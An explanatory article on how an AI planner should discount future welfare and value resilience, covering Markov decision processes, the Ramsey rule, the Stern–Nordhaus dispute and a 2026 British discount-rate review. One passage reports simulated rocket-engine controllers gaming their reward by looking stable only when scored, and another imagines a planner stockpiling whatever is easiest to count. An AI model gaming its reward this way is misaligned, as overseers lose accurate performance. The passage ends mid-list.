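# How an AI planner should weigh present welfare against uncertain future resilience

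## What an AI planner's objective has to decide

An AI planner is a computer system that chooses a sequence of actions for an organisation or a society by maximising a stated objective, meaning a rule that ranks the possible futures. It might divide a health budget between treatment and stockpiles, schedule repairs to a water network, or choose which land to buy before the sea rises. Each of these choices places a present burden on people, who give up money, services or freedom now to prepare for later. In return they get resilience, a system's capacity to keep working through a shock, recover from it and adapt. A system without resilience is fragile, and a shock does it large or lasting damage. People bear the burden now whether or not a shock comes, but they benefit only later, and only if one does.

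The land purchase is a real case: *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017) describes research on buying coastal habitat for migrating birds. Low-lying ground will flood, but nobody knows how soon or how far, and the budget covers only some of the inland sites that could replace it. Planning algorithms can search for a good schedule of purchases, but someone must first specify what the purchases should achieve.

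### Markov decision processes

The usual way to write such a problem down is as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state, for instance "reserve full, no epidemic". The planner takes an action. Transition probabilities then give the chance of each possible next state, and a reward, which is a single number, scores the step. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that bears on what happens next. The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. The planner looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

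E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … ]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, while rewards at every step count equally when γ = 1.

Changing only γ, the weight a planner puts on later reward, can change its best action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a bus engine with low or high mileage, which a manager can keep or replace each period. A low-mileage engine yields 1 and has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one. A high-mileage engine yields 0.2 and stays as it is. Replacement costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. The planner values each state at the highest available total of reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 0.9, replacing a high-mileage engine is worth 4.31 and running it one more period before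 replacing it is worth 4.08, so the manager should replace it at once. With γ = 0.5, replacing it is worth about 0.23 and running it forever is worth 0.4, so the manager should never replace it. The best choice switches at a γ of about 0.61.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns a policy by trial and error), conjectured that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). The conjecture leaves the discounting open, but a constant γ limits which preferences the rewards can represent. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) assigned utilities to seven endless walks along a cliff with three parallel paths, where the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Rewards that fit five of the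 walks put the other two in the wrong order, whatever the value of γ. Pitis argues that the utilities are nonetheless rational, since they satisfy seven axioms for planning. Using a constant γ therefore makes an assumption about what people want, and that assumption needs to be justified.

### What a discount factor means in years

Economists usually speak of a social discount rate r, the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the value of later benefits and costs. With yearly steps the two are tied by γ = 1/(1 + r), so γ = 0.99 means a rate of about 1% a year. (Where r itself should come from is an old dispute, which economists conduct mostly through the Ramsey rule, a formula that adds impatience to an allowance for growing incomes.)

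The conversion holds only for yearly steps. If the planner acts daily, γ = 0.99 reduces the weight on future outcomes by 1% for each day of delay, leaving less than 3% after a year.

| Step length, with γ = 0.99 | Weight left after 1 year | Weight left after 50 years | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 99% | 61% | 100 years |
| One month | 89% | 0.2% | about 8 years |
| One day | 2.6% | practically none | 100 days |

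Under the daily setting, a loss of £100bn nine years away counts for less than a penny today. To discount at 1% a year in daily steps, a programmer would have to set γ to about 0.99997.

The last column gives the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. It is a rule of thumb, not a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight, and the weights shrink gradually after that. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, notes that 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the process ends at the next step. This reading is natural for a game or a conversation, but for a country planned in yearly steps, γ = 0.99 would mean a 1% chance each year that nobody is left to plan for.

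Engineers have ways to avoid the step-length trap. One is to raise γ to the power of the step length, as the experiments in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) did to avoid what that paper calls "unfair shortsightedness". *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the horizon in physical time and calculated γ from it. The paper's controller for a simulated rocket-type engine was trained with intervals between decisions ranging from 0.25 to 8 time units, and with a horizon of 10 units throughout. By the paper's formula, γ is 0.975 at the shortest interval and 0.2 at the longest. Both values represent the same attitude to time, although one looks extremely patient and the other extremely impatient, so a reader can learn almost nothing from γ without knowing the step length.

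Holme and colleagues chose their horizon partly because it matched the slow processes in the engine and partly because it improved training. Choosing a horizon to help training is common. A γ below 1 keeps an endless sum finite and makes the calculation converge, because each sweep of the standard solution method multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth can take up to 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The problem is worse for methods that learn from experience, because a γ close to 1 makes the updates noisy and the training unstable, as Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. Rawat observes that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences, while people who build learning systems often treat it as a setting to tune.

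Some papers do not tune γ. *XQCfD* (2026), a method for speeding up learning with existing data, sets the effective horizon at one fifth of the length of the task and then forces γ into the range 0.95 to 0.995. This is sensible for a short task in a simulator. Nobody has proposed it for public budgets, but it would give a 50-year plan a horizon of 20 years with yearly steps and 200 days with daily steps.

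### Three choices inside one formula

Choosing γ settles only how much later welfare counts. The formula also contains a decision about risk, because it takes a plain average over possible futures. A certain loss of £10bn therefore counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing £100bn, though many people would not regard them as equal. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats adding up over time and averaging over uncertainty as separate operations, either of which can be changed without the other. A planner could minimise the cost of the worst period instead of the total, or give extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of taking a plain average.

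Time and risk also interact, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict. Moghimi and colleagues built a grid in which an agent commits to one of six targets at different distances. The nearest gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal chance, the second 70 or 0, the fourth a certain 20, and the farthest 40 or 30. They computed the best target for three degrees of risk aversion under two kinds of discounting: a constant γ of 0.8, and hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on later rewards falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Each of the six combinations had a different best target. Moving from constant to hyperbolic discounting changed the risk-neutral agent's best target to a nearer one (from the second to the first) and the most risk-averse agent's to a farther one (from the fourth to the sixth). They chose the rewards to produce this effect, so the grid doesn't show how common it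 is, but it does show that an instruction to be more patient is incomplete unless it also specifies how much risk matters.

The remaining choice is whether resilience has value beyond the losses it prevents. If it doesn't, the Markov decision process needs no special term for a reserve, a spare pump or a trained emergency team. The state includes the size of the reserve, the transition probabilities reflect how much milder a shock is when the reserve is full, and the value of holding the reserve follows from the calculation. If resilience is also worth something in its own right, perhaps because people want to live in a society that can cope whether or not it ever has to, the reward at each step becomes W + λK, where W is welfare, K is the capacity held in reserve and λ is the weight given to each unit of that capacity.

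The two can recommend different things. With λ above zero, the planner may spend resources on reserve capacity that it expects never to use. If the model already includes the losses that the reserve prevents, adding λ to represent them counts them twice. A good reason to add such a term anyway is that the model probably leaves out shocks that nobody thought of. A λ added for that reason corrects for flawed forecasts, so it should shrink as forecasts improve, unlike a λ that represents something people value for itself.

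Rewarding sturdiness directly also carries a practical risk, which Holme and colleagues encountered when they rewarded controllers of a simulated rocket engine for signs of stability. Under early versions of the reward, some controllers made the engine look steady whenever the score was taken, though it ran irregularly in between. Others scored well by producing a flat state with no working combustion waves. The researchers fixed this by scoring the whole interval and penalising the flat state. Similarly, a health service planner rewarded for stockpiles could fill warehouses with whatever is easiest to count.

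### A reserve against an epidemic

We can compare the different answers using an invented case in which pounds stand in for welfare. A health planner can divert £4bn of treatment today into a reserve. There is a 10% chance of an epidemic in year 50, which would cost £100bn without the reserve and nothing with it. The £4bn reserve therefore saves an expected £10bn before discounting.

A risk-neutral planner that does not discount the future builds the reserve. It still does so with yearly steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.995, the top of the range in *XQCfD*, which makes the saving worth £7.8bn today. At γ = 0.95, the bottom of that range, the saving is worth about £0.8bn, so the planner keeps treating today's patients instead. Both values are ordinary settings in machine learning, and a programmer could switch from one to the other to make training run better.

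Factors other than discounting could also change the decision. There is a 90% chance that the epidemic never comes and the planner has withheld £4bn of care for a reserve nobody uses, and a 10% chance that the reserve prevents a catastrophe. A planner that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or values preparedness for its own sake, will lean towards the reserve even at a γ that would otherwise rule it out. The example also assumes that the probability is known, but for many real dangers nobody can give such a figure.

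At present these decisions often fall to whoever writes the software. Hall and colleagues complain that engineers who automate the allocation of scarce resources increasingly have to make assumptions about what society wants, and mostly do so by following industry convention. Asking the people affected does not immediately settle the matter, because their preferences differ. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies a single agent that acts for several people with different discount factors, and gives a case in which the strategy with the highest total welfare is one that none of them would have chosen alone. The £4bn decision, and every decision like it, therefore raises the questions of what the weights on present welfare, risk and resilience should be, and who or what should supply them.

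## Maximising discounted welfare, and the dispute over the rate

Most economists would have the planner maximise the discounted sum of welfare and give resilience no separate weight. The planner can then compare a reserve with any other investment, weighing its expected saving, discounted to today, against what the same money would achieve if spent on a hospital, a school or a tax cut.

A common scale makes the cost of a precaution hard to overlook. Suppose the £4bn for the epidemic reserve were instead invested at 5.5% a year after inflation. In 50 years it would grow to £58bn, enough to cover more than half of the £100bn loss if the epidemic came. If it didn't, which has a 90% chance, people would have £58bn to spend on something else, whereas the reserve would be of no use to them. The comparison assumes that somebody invests the money and leaves it alone for 50 years, and that money can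 compensate for what an epidemic destroys.

There is also a formal case for the discounted sum. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans listed conditions that together require a ranking of consumption paths to take this form. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, highlight two of them. Independence means that years in which two plans are identical don't affect which plan is better. Stationarity means that if two plans have identical first years, removing that year doesn't change their ranking. For a plan judged best today to still be judged best when its later steps arrive, the discount rate and the measure of welfare must stay fixed as time passes.

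These conditions are stricter than they look. Independence implies that a lean year does the same harm after a good year as after another lean one, which is doubtful for anybody who cares about recovery from shocks. Millner and Heal also reject the claim that consistent planning requires a discounted sum, because plans can stay consistent under weaker conditions that allow other objectives. The case for the discounted sum therefore rests mostly on its usefulness as a common scale, which depends on the discount rate.

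### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the social discount rate is named after Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save. The rate measures how much more than £1 of consumption people would need next year to make up for losing £1 of consumption now. Let c₀ and c₁ be consumption per person this year and next. U(c) is the welfare from consuming c, and U′(c) is marginal utility, the welfare from one more pound. The planner maximises U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) and so on through later years, where δ is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less each year only because it is later.

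1. Giving up £1 now costs U′(c₀) of welfare.
2. Receiving £(1 + r) next year adds (1 + r) × U′(c₁)/(1 + δ).
3. The two balance when 1 + r = (1 + δ) × U′(c₀)/U′(c₁).
4. Suppose that marginal utility falls by about μ% whenever consumption rises by 1%, so that U′(c) = c^(−μ). If consumption grows at rate g, then U′(c₀)/U′(c₁) = (1 + g)^μ, and 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ.
5. When the rates are small, this is very nearly **r = δ + μg**.

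The rule contains two reasons to discount. The first, δ, is impatience about welfare itself. The second, μg, is that if people will be richer later, an extra pound will do them less good. If the planner expects people to become poorer, g is negative and this term raises the value of a later pound.

Millner and Heal explain μ by considering a transfer of one dollar from one person to another who has half as much, with some of the money lost on the way. Someone who would accept a loss of up to half has a μ of 1, and someone who would accept up to three quarters has a μ of 2. Values between 1 and 4 are common. In the standard model μ also measures aversion to risk, so a planner that becomes more cautious about risk also becomes less willing to make sacrifices for richer descendants.

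Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate a little, because an extra pound is worth most in the futures where people turn out poor. The economist Christian Gollier, for example, recommends δ = 0 and μ = 2. With average growth of 2%, these values would give a rate of 4%, but allowing for uncertainty lowers it to 3.6%. Planners who disagree about δ and μ can still arrive at almost the same rate. Millner and Heal compare Gollier's rate with the British government's 3.5% for projects of up to 30 years, which came from δ = 1.5%, μ = 1 and the same average growth.

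Anyone who programs a planner also has to check what its rewards measure. The yearly discount factor should be 1/(1 + r) if they are pounds of consumption, and 1/(1 + δ) if they are units of welfare. Welfare units already reflect the fact that an extra pound is worth less as people grow richer, so discounting them at r would count the effect of growth twice. The £10bn that the epidemic reserve is expected to save can now stand for consumption, so it should be discounted at r.

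### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when Nicholas Stern, then head of Britain's Government Economic Service, published a review of the economics of climate change for the government. The *Stern Review* estimated that unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year, and perhaps 20%, and called for immediate deep cuts in emissions.

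Stern and his supporters argue on ethical grounds that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later, so δ should cover only the chance that nobody will be left to benefit. The *Review* set δ at 0.1% a year. With μ = 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate is 1.4%.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models of climate and the economy, argued in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that δ and μ must together reproduce observed returns and savings. If capital returns 5% and consumption grows at 2%, μ = 1 requires δ = 3%, while δ = 0 requires μ = 2.5. Stern's low δ and low μ together imply a return below 5%. Nordhaus's 2007 model used δ = 1.5% and μ = 2, which imply a return of about 5.5% when growth is about 2%.

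| Values used | δ | μ | g | r | £10bn in year 50 is worth today | Build the £4bn reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £5.0bn | Yes |
| Nordhaus's 2007 model | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £0.7bn | No |
| Stern's δ with a higher μ | 0.1% | 2.25 | 2% | 4.6% | £1.1bn | No |

The decision switches at a rate of about 1.85%. The last row comes from an experiment Nordhaus ran on his DICE model to find out how far discounting explained Stern's conclusions. With his usual settings, the best carbon price for 2005 was about $17 a ton. Cutting δ to 0.1% and changing nothing else raised it to $159. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised μ to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed returns, and the price fell back to just under $20. A planner can therefore treat the generations almost equally and still do little for later ones, because it expects them to be rich. In the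 2006 paper, Nordhaus mostly blames Stern's near-zero δ, which he confusingly calls "the social discount rate", but in the abstract of the journal version, Nordhaus (2007), he blames the near-zero rate "combined with a specific utility function".

Nordhaus thinks Stern's values lead to conclusions that few people would accept. Applying them to the whole economy in DICE would cut the world's current consumption by about 14%. The beneficiaries would be much better off than the people making the sacrifice. On the *Review*'s own growth forecast, consumption per person rises from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage. Nordhaus also imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01% a year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's values would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it. Even a 10% chance of the wrinkle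 would justify paying almost 2%, so a small change to a forecast about the 23rd century could redirect a trillion dollars now.

This is a serious problem for an automated planner, which might act on such revisions faster than anyone could check them. The argument that our descendants will be richer is less secure, because it depends on growth continuing. If consumption stopped growing, Nordhaus's δ and μ would give a rate of 1.5%, the £10bn saving would be worth £4.7bn today, and a planner using his values would build the reserve.

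Market returns are also an incomplete guide. Millner and Heal point out that government bonds rarely run for more than 30 years, so there is no market price for a safe payment further away than that. People who are not yet born also cannot buy or sell anything. Suppose that parents give their children's welfare half the weight of their own. Market prices may reflect that weighting, but a planner that also gives the children some weight directly will be more patient than the parents, even if the parents are consistent and the markets work perfectly. *Discounting Nordhaus* objects on grounds of class as well as age, because in the classical theory of growth the Ramsey rule describes how the owners of capital save. A planner that takes its values from market returns therefore adopts the preferences of capitalists.

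Some market evidence does cover longer horizons, and it supports lower rates. In Britain and Singapore people can buy a home outright or on a very long lease, and the difference in price shows what buyers will pay now for the use of a property after the lease ends. Stefano Giglio and colleagues, whose work Millner and Heal describe, used these prices to infer a discount rate of about 2.6% for benefits more than a century away, although property returned about 6% on average. Even someone who trusts markets should therefore hesitate to apply an average return to every horizon. At 2.6%, the epidemic saving would be worth £2.8bn, much closer to the cost of the reserve but still below it.

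Knowing what the £4bn would otherwise fund settles part of the dispute. If it would go into productive investment, the planner gives up the market return by building the reserve, whatever its ethical views. If it would pay for treatment, the planner gives up present welfare and has to weigh that against later welfare. Millner and Heal recommend converting every effect on investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discounting all consumption at the same rate. This is correct in principle but laborious, since borrowing to fund the reserve may displace different spending than an income tax would. δ and μ must still be chosen on ethical grounds.

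### Should later welfare count for less?

Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they were later, and attributed the habit to weak imagination. Another economist, Roy Harrod, called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an injury matters no less because it happens in a hundred years, just as it matters no less because it happens a thousand miles away. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen accepted that many later effects are less certain, but held that a planner should discount them only for being improbable.

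John Broome, a philosopher and economist, adds that a positive δ makes the badness of an event depend on when somebody judges it. With δ at 1%, an observer in Julius Caesar's day would have given a death in the Second World War less than a four-hundred-millionth of the weight of a death in Caesar's own campaigns. An observer today finds that weighting absurd, and the ancient observer could have predicted this reaction.

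One defence of a positive δ is compatible with the principle of equal treatment and is based on probability. A policy cannot help people who never exist, and a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, as in the *Stern Review*, adds up to nearly 10% over a century. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends this to any event from outside the model after which the future would be equally good whichever policy the planner had chosen. For climate policy, Mintz-Woo counts a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, a 1% chance that people will have left Earth and a 1% chance that they will live on Earth in some way that climate policy does not affect. Together these give a δ of about 0.12%. For the epidemic reserve, a universal cure might be such an event, since afterwards it would hardly matter whether the stockpile existed.

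Defenders of this version can answer Broome. The ancient observer was unsure what would happen in the 20th century, whereas we know, so we have good reason to use different weights from the observer's. Anyone whose δ reflects impatience alone cannot give this answer. Broome would still prefer planners to list the possible futures and their probabilities openly. Mintz-Woo replies that a discount rate is simpler, because it doesn't require anyone to say how good or bad extinction would be.

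For an AI planner, Broome's approach is safer whenever the planner can affect the risk. If a programmer folds a yearly extinction risk into a fixed γ, the planner will treat that risk as unchangeable and calculate no benefit from reducing it. Putting the risk in the transition probabilities solves this, but then someone has to put a value on extinction.

Oddly, a greater risk of human extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, even for a planner that models the risk correctly. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes this risk from the risk of individual death. A family can partly offset the risk of individual death by having children, who will enjoy what their parents do not live to enjoy, but nothing offsets the risk of extinction, so it always adds to impatience. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more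 years, while with a risk of 1% it can expect about 100. Surviving one particular danger therefore gains ten times as many expected years when the constant risk is lower.

Other defenders of a positive δ worry about what equal treatment would demand of people alive now. If δ is zero, a project that gives each later generation a tiny benefit can justify taking everything from the present one, if enough generations follow. Millner and Heal calculate that when investments return 5%, μ = 2 and δ is close to zero, the best savings plan requires each generation to keep 97.6% of its wealth intact, which they call excessively burdensome. This figure is a share of wealth, not income, so it sounds more demanding than it is. All income in their model comes from wealth, and the plan amounts to saving about half of that income. That is still a lot, though a higher μ would reduce it without any discounting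 of welfare.

Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, question impartiality and fault Stern for ignoring agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to Hume in which people owe more to those close to them. Parents may put their own children first, and a generation may perhaps put itself and its children ahead of strangers born centuries later. This would justify discounting, but family closeness does not obviously fade at a constant yearly rate, and it is unclear whether a public planner should share a parent's partiality.

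Treating all generations equally also raises a mathematical difficulty. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete and continuous ranking of infinite streams of welfare can both count every change that benefits some generation and harms none as an improvement, and rank two streams equally when they differ only in that two generations have swapped places. Ending the calculation at some distant date avoids the contradiction, but without discounting the best plan may depend heavily on the date chosen. According to Mintz-Woo, Broome responds to a similar result of Koopmans's by giving up continuity instead of equal treatment.

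Of these arguments, only the one from probability gives a specific rate, which is around 0.1% for climate policy. The others may justify a higher rate, but they don't lead to 1.5% or 3%, which come from fitting a model to market returns.

### An AI with a 5% rate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued against pure time preference by applying it to both the future and the past. At 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today would be worth the torture of 168 people a century from now. At the same rate, it would be worth burning more than 1.2 billion people today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with the further point that an AI with such a rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend its resources seeking a way to travel back in time, because past welfare would count for so much more.

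The time-travel argument assumes that the AI attaches its weights to calendar dates and extends them backwards. Ordinary planners do not do this. A Markov decision process adds up rewards from the present onwards and gives the past no weight. The comparison between today and the next century is the stronger argument because it does not need this assumption.

Neither argument applies to the μg part of a discount rate on consumption. Yudkowsky explicitly exempts opportunity costs and the chance of catastrophe from his argument, and growth should be exempt too. Suppose that people today are 20 times as rich as people were in 1600. With μ = 1, an extra pound would have done 20 times as much good then, which is plausible given how poor people were, and far less than a ratio of a billion. Growth also gives no reason to count a death by burning in 1600 as worse than one now.

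The argument still applies to δ. Carried back in the same way, the 1.5% rate in Nordhaus's 2007 model would make Bruno's life outweigh about 430 lives today, and Stern's 0.1% would make it outweigh one and a half. The argument also applies to a planner whose rewards measure welfare directly and whose programmer has taken γ from a market interest rate. With yearly steps, a γ of 0.95 would make such a planner accept the 168 later victims.

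Yudkowsky is equally critical of developers who avoid discounting by giving an AI a planning horizon of a thousand years, since the AI would have no reason to prevent a disaster in year 1,001. Diamond's theorem explains why such cut-offs are tempting. A better model might include a value for what the planner leaves behind at the end of the period, though someone would have to choose that value too.

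### What experts recommend

In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on social discounting what overall rate they would use to appraise public projects, and what values they would give δ, μ and other components. Millner and Heal plot the answers for δ and μ, which vary widely. With growth of 2%, $1m in a hundred years is worth $1m today to an expert who chose zero for both, but $2 to one who chose a δ of 6% and a μ of 4.

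Experts agreed much more closely on the overall rate. Drupp and colleagues received answers from more than 200 experts. The median recommended risk-free rate was 2%, which over three quarters found acceptable. Most did not simply apply the Ramsey rule to their own values of δ, μ and g. At 2%, the epidemic saving is worth £3.7bn today, so a planner using the median rate would narrowly decide against the £4bn reserve.

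A 2023 survey of philosophers by the same research group found that philosophers and economists support similar climate policies for different reasons. This agreement is useful to a government that needs a discount rate, but an AI planner may apply the rate to problems the experts did not have in mind. Two experts who agree on 2% while expecting steady growth could disagree if growth stops, because one may have reached 2% through μg and the other through δ.

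### When nobody is sure of the rate

The economist Martin Weitzman doubted Stern's very low discount rate in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), but he stressed that economists are much less sure which rate to use than they admit. In 1998, he had shown that such uncertainty itself lowers the effective rate for distant benefits.

The result comes from averaging discount factors instead of rates. Suppose the planner thinks 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be the correct rate for all time, and wants to know what £100 at various dates is worth today.

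| Years ahead | Worth at 1.4% | Worth at 5.5% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £87.0 | £58.5 | £72.8 | 3.2% |
| 50 | £49.9 | £6.9 | £28.4 | 2.6% |
| 100 | £24.9 | £0.5 | £12.7 | 2.1% |
| 200 | £6.2 | less than 1p | £3.1 | 1.8% |

At first the effective rate is near 3.45%, the midpoint of the two rates. After a century or so, the £100 is worth almost nothing if the high rate is correct, so nearly all of the average comes from the low rate. Brody and Hughston (2018) explain in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* that averaging any finite number of constant rates in this way eventually brings the effective rate down to the lowest of them. If opinions instead spread smoothly down towards zero, the effective rate can keep falling towards zero. In their example, the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean L, and the weight on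 a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + Lt). With a mean of 4%, a benefit 50 years away keeps a third of its value, compared with 14% at a constant rate of 4%.

If the planner averages the two discount factors, the epidemic reserve's £10bn saving is worth £2.8bn, compared with £1.8bn at the midpoint rate. That is still too little to justify building the reserve, unless the planner is about 77% confident in the lower rate. Weitzman's result matters most for benefits a century or more away, such as those from storing nuclear waste safely.

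The decline in the effective rate also depends on the uncertainty lasting. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, with high and low years cancelling out, the effective rate would stay at about 3.4% however far ahead the planner looked. Gollier raised a more awkward objection in 2004. The planner could average what £1 invested now will be worth later, instead of what £100 in the future is worth now. The same two rates then give an effective rate of 4.3% at 50 years, and it rises towards the higher rate as the horizon lengthens. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010 by showing that the two methods agree once the calculation allows for how much an extra pound is worth in each possible future. The long-run rate then falls towards its lowest possible value.

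Averaging can also serve as a compromise between people who disagree on ethics, although no future discovery will show which of them was right. Millner and Heal averaged the δ and μ values from the Drupp survey in this way, and the resulting rate fell as the horizon lengthened, whether they assumed growth of 1%, 2% or 3%. However, a planner that averages over ethical views can abandon its earlier plans simply because distant dates have come closer.

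## Treating resilience as insurance

The discount rates considered so far depend mainly on how long people must wait for a benefit, and little on the circumstances in which it arrives. Those circumstances matter for the epidemic reserve, which benefits people only when an epidemic has made them poorer. Many economists would deal with this inside the ordinary welfare calculation. They think resilience needs no value of its own, because a planner that counts how badly people need an extra pound in a bad year already has a reason to protect them against bad years.

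The argument depends on μ, the elasticity of marginal utility. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend a μ of 1.25 for Britain. At that value, if someone's income halves, an extra pound does them about 2.4 (2^1.25) times as much good as before.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that consumption halves. One project pays £100m only if that happens, and another pays £11.1m only if it doesn't. Both have an expected payment of £10m, so a planner that compares only expected payments would be indifferent between them. Measured by the good they do, and expressed in pounds for a year when consumption hasn't halved, the protective project is worth £24m and the other £10m. Householders reason in much the same way when they buy fire insurance even though insurers pay out less on average than they collect.

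A planner that followed this approach would set λ, the separate weight on reserve capacity, to zero. It would still build reserves, but only where the expected good they would do in bad times exceeds the good the money could do now.

### Systematic risk and the consumption beta

An insurer can cover house fires because few houses burn at once. Much of the risk in public projects can be spread in the same way. If a bridge costs twice what the engineers expected, each taxpayer loses a few pounds, and other projects will come in under budget. Systematic risk cannot be spread this way, because the project's benefits rise and fall with everybody's income.

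In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments could ignore the risk of their projects because they spread the gains and losses across so many people. Their proof assumes that a project's returns are statistically independent of what people would otherwise have earned. This assumption fits a motorway poorly, because motorways carry more traffic in a boom, and it fits an epidemic reserve even worse. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom conclude that the theorem does not apply to the British government.

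The usual measure of systematic risk is the consumption beta (β), roughly the percentage by which a project's net benefits change when total consumption changes by 1%. With a beta of 1, net benefits rise and fall in proportion to consumption. With a beta of 0, they are as likely to be high in bad times as in good, and with a negative beta, they are greatest when people are poor, as with insurance.

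To see how beta affects the discount rate, let m be the weight the planner puts today on a pound in some possible future, which is high if people there are poor, and let B be the project's benefit in that future. The project is worth the average of m × B, which splits into two parts:

E[m × B] = E[m] × E[B] + Cov(m, B)

The first part is what the expected benefit would be worth if it were certain, so the planner can calculate it with a risk-free rate. The second is the covariance, which is negative for the motorway and positive for the reserve. Economists usually convert it into a risk premium, an amount added to the yearly discount rate. If consumption growth varies from year to year in a bell-shaped pattern with standard deviation σ, the premium is approximately

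β × μ × σ²

This is the consumption capital asset pricing model, and it gives tiny premiums. With μ = 1.25 and σ = 2%, a project with a beta of 1 has a risk premium of 0.05%, which lowers the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 2.5%. If ordinary booms and recessions were the only risks, planners could almost follow Arrow and Lind.

### What rare disasters change

Bell-shaped variation makes catastrophes very unlikely, but the value of a pound rises fastest in catastrophes. In an invented economy with a 1% chance each year that consumption falls by 30%, and with μ = 1.25, a pound does 1.56 times as much good in a disaster year as in a normal one.

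This raises the average weight on a guaranteed pound next year by 0.56%, so the risk-free rate falls by about 0.56 percentage points. About two thirds of the fall comes from lower average growth, and the rest from uncertainty about growth, which also lowered Gollier's rate.

The same small risk also means that different projects need different premiums. A project that loses 30% of its benefits in the disaster needs an extra premium of about 0.17 percentage points, over three times the premium for ordinary fluctuations. A project that pays only in the disaster has a negative premium, because each pound it is expected to pay is worth about 55% more than a pound paid with certainty.

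The risk of extinction is a reason to use a higher discount rate, because nobody may be left to receive later benefits, while the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors in poverty is a reason to use a lower one. A planner with a single setting for "catastrophic risk" would confuse the two, and official British guidance did something close to this for more than twenty years.

### The 2026 review of Britain's discount rate

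The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, formerly used a discount rate of 3.5%, which included 1% for catastrophic risk, a term called L. (The δ of 1.5% that Millner and Heal attribute to the British government is this 1% plus 0.5% for pure time preference.) According to Freeman and Groom, L combined existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, without specifying how much each contributed. A department planning for a pandemic therefore had to apply a higher discount rate to the benefits because of catastrophic risk.

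Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the rate for the Treasury, recommended the following changes in June 2026.

| Component | Former guidance | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | 2% (the formula gives 1.875%) |
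| L | 1%, for catastrophic risk | 1%, for systematic risk |
| Rate for a standard project | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. The new one is closer to growth over the last 50 years and to official forecasts. The evidence suggests that μ is somewhere between 1 and 1.5, and choosing 1.25 also lets the Treasury use the same number to compare rich and poor people today and to compare people today with their richer or poorer successors.

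Freeman and Groom treat the Ramsey rule as approximate. They checked its answer against the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which in June 2026 were between 1.7% and 2.2% for terms of ten to forty years, and against other countries' practice and their own survey. This is sensible because the formula alone allows a wide range of rates. The lowest plausible values they give for its components produce a risk-free rate of 0%, and the highest produce 3.1%. At 0% the epidemic saving would be worth the full £10bn today, and at 3.1% about £2.2bn.

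L keeps its value of 1% but now means something else. Freeman and Groom moved survivable disasters into the risk-free rate, put obsolescence into the forecast of a project's benefits, and dropped individual mortality. They also judge that the old figure overstated the chance of total collapse. What remains is a premium for systematic risk, and the evidence on its size is inconsistent:

- A welfare model that includes rare disasters supports a premium of about 0.5% for the average public project.
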